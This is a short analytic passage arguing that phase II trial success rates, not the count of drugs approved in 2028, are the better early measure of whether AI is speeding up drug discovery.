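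The number of drugs approved in 2028 will be a poor measure of AI's effect on medicine, because most of those drugs entered trials before 2024. Success in phase II is a better early sign, because about half of past phase II trials missed their main goal. If drugs that AI helped to choose fail phase II much less often, in enough trials to rule out luck, that would be good evidence that AI has begun to remove the bottleneck that sequencing and screening left in place.
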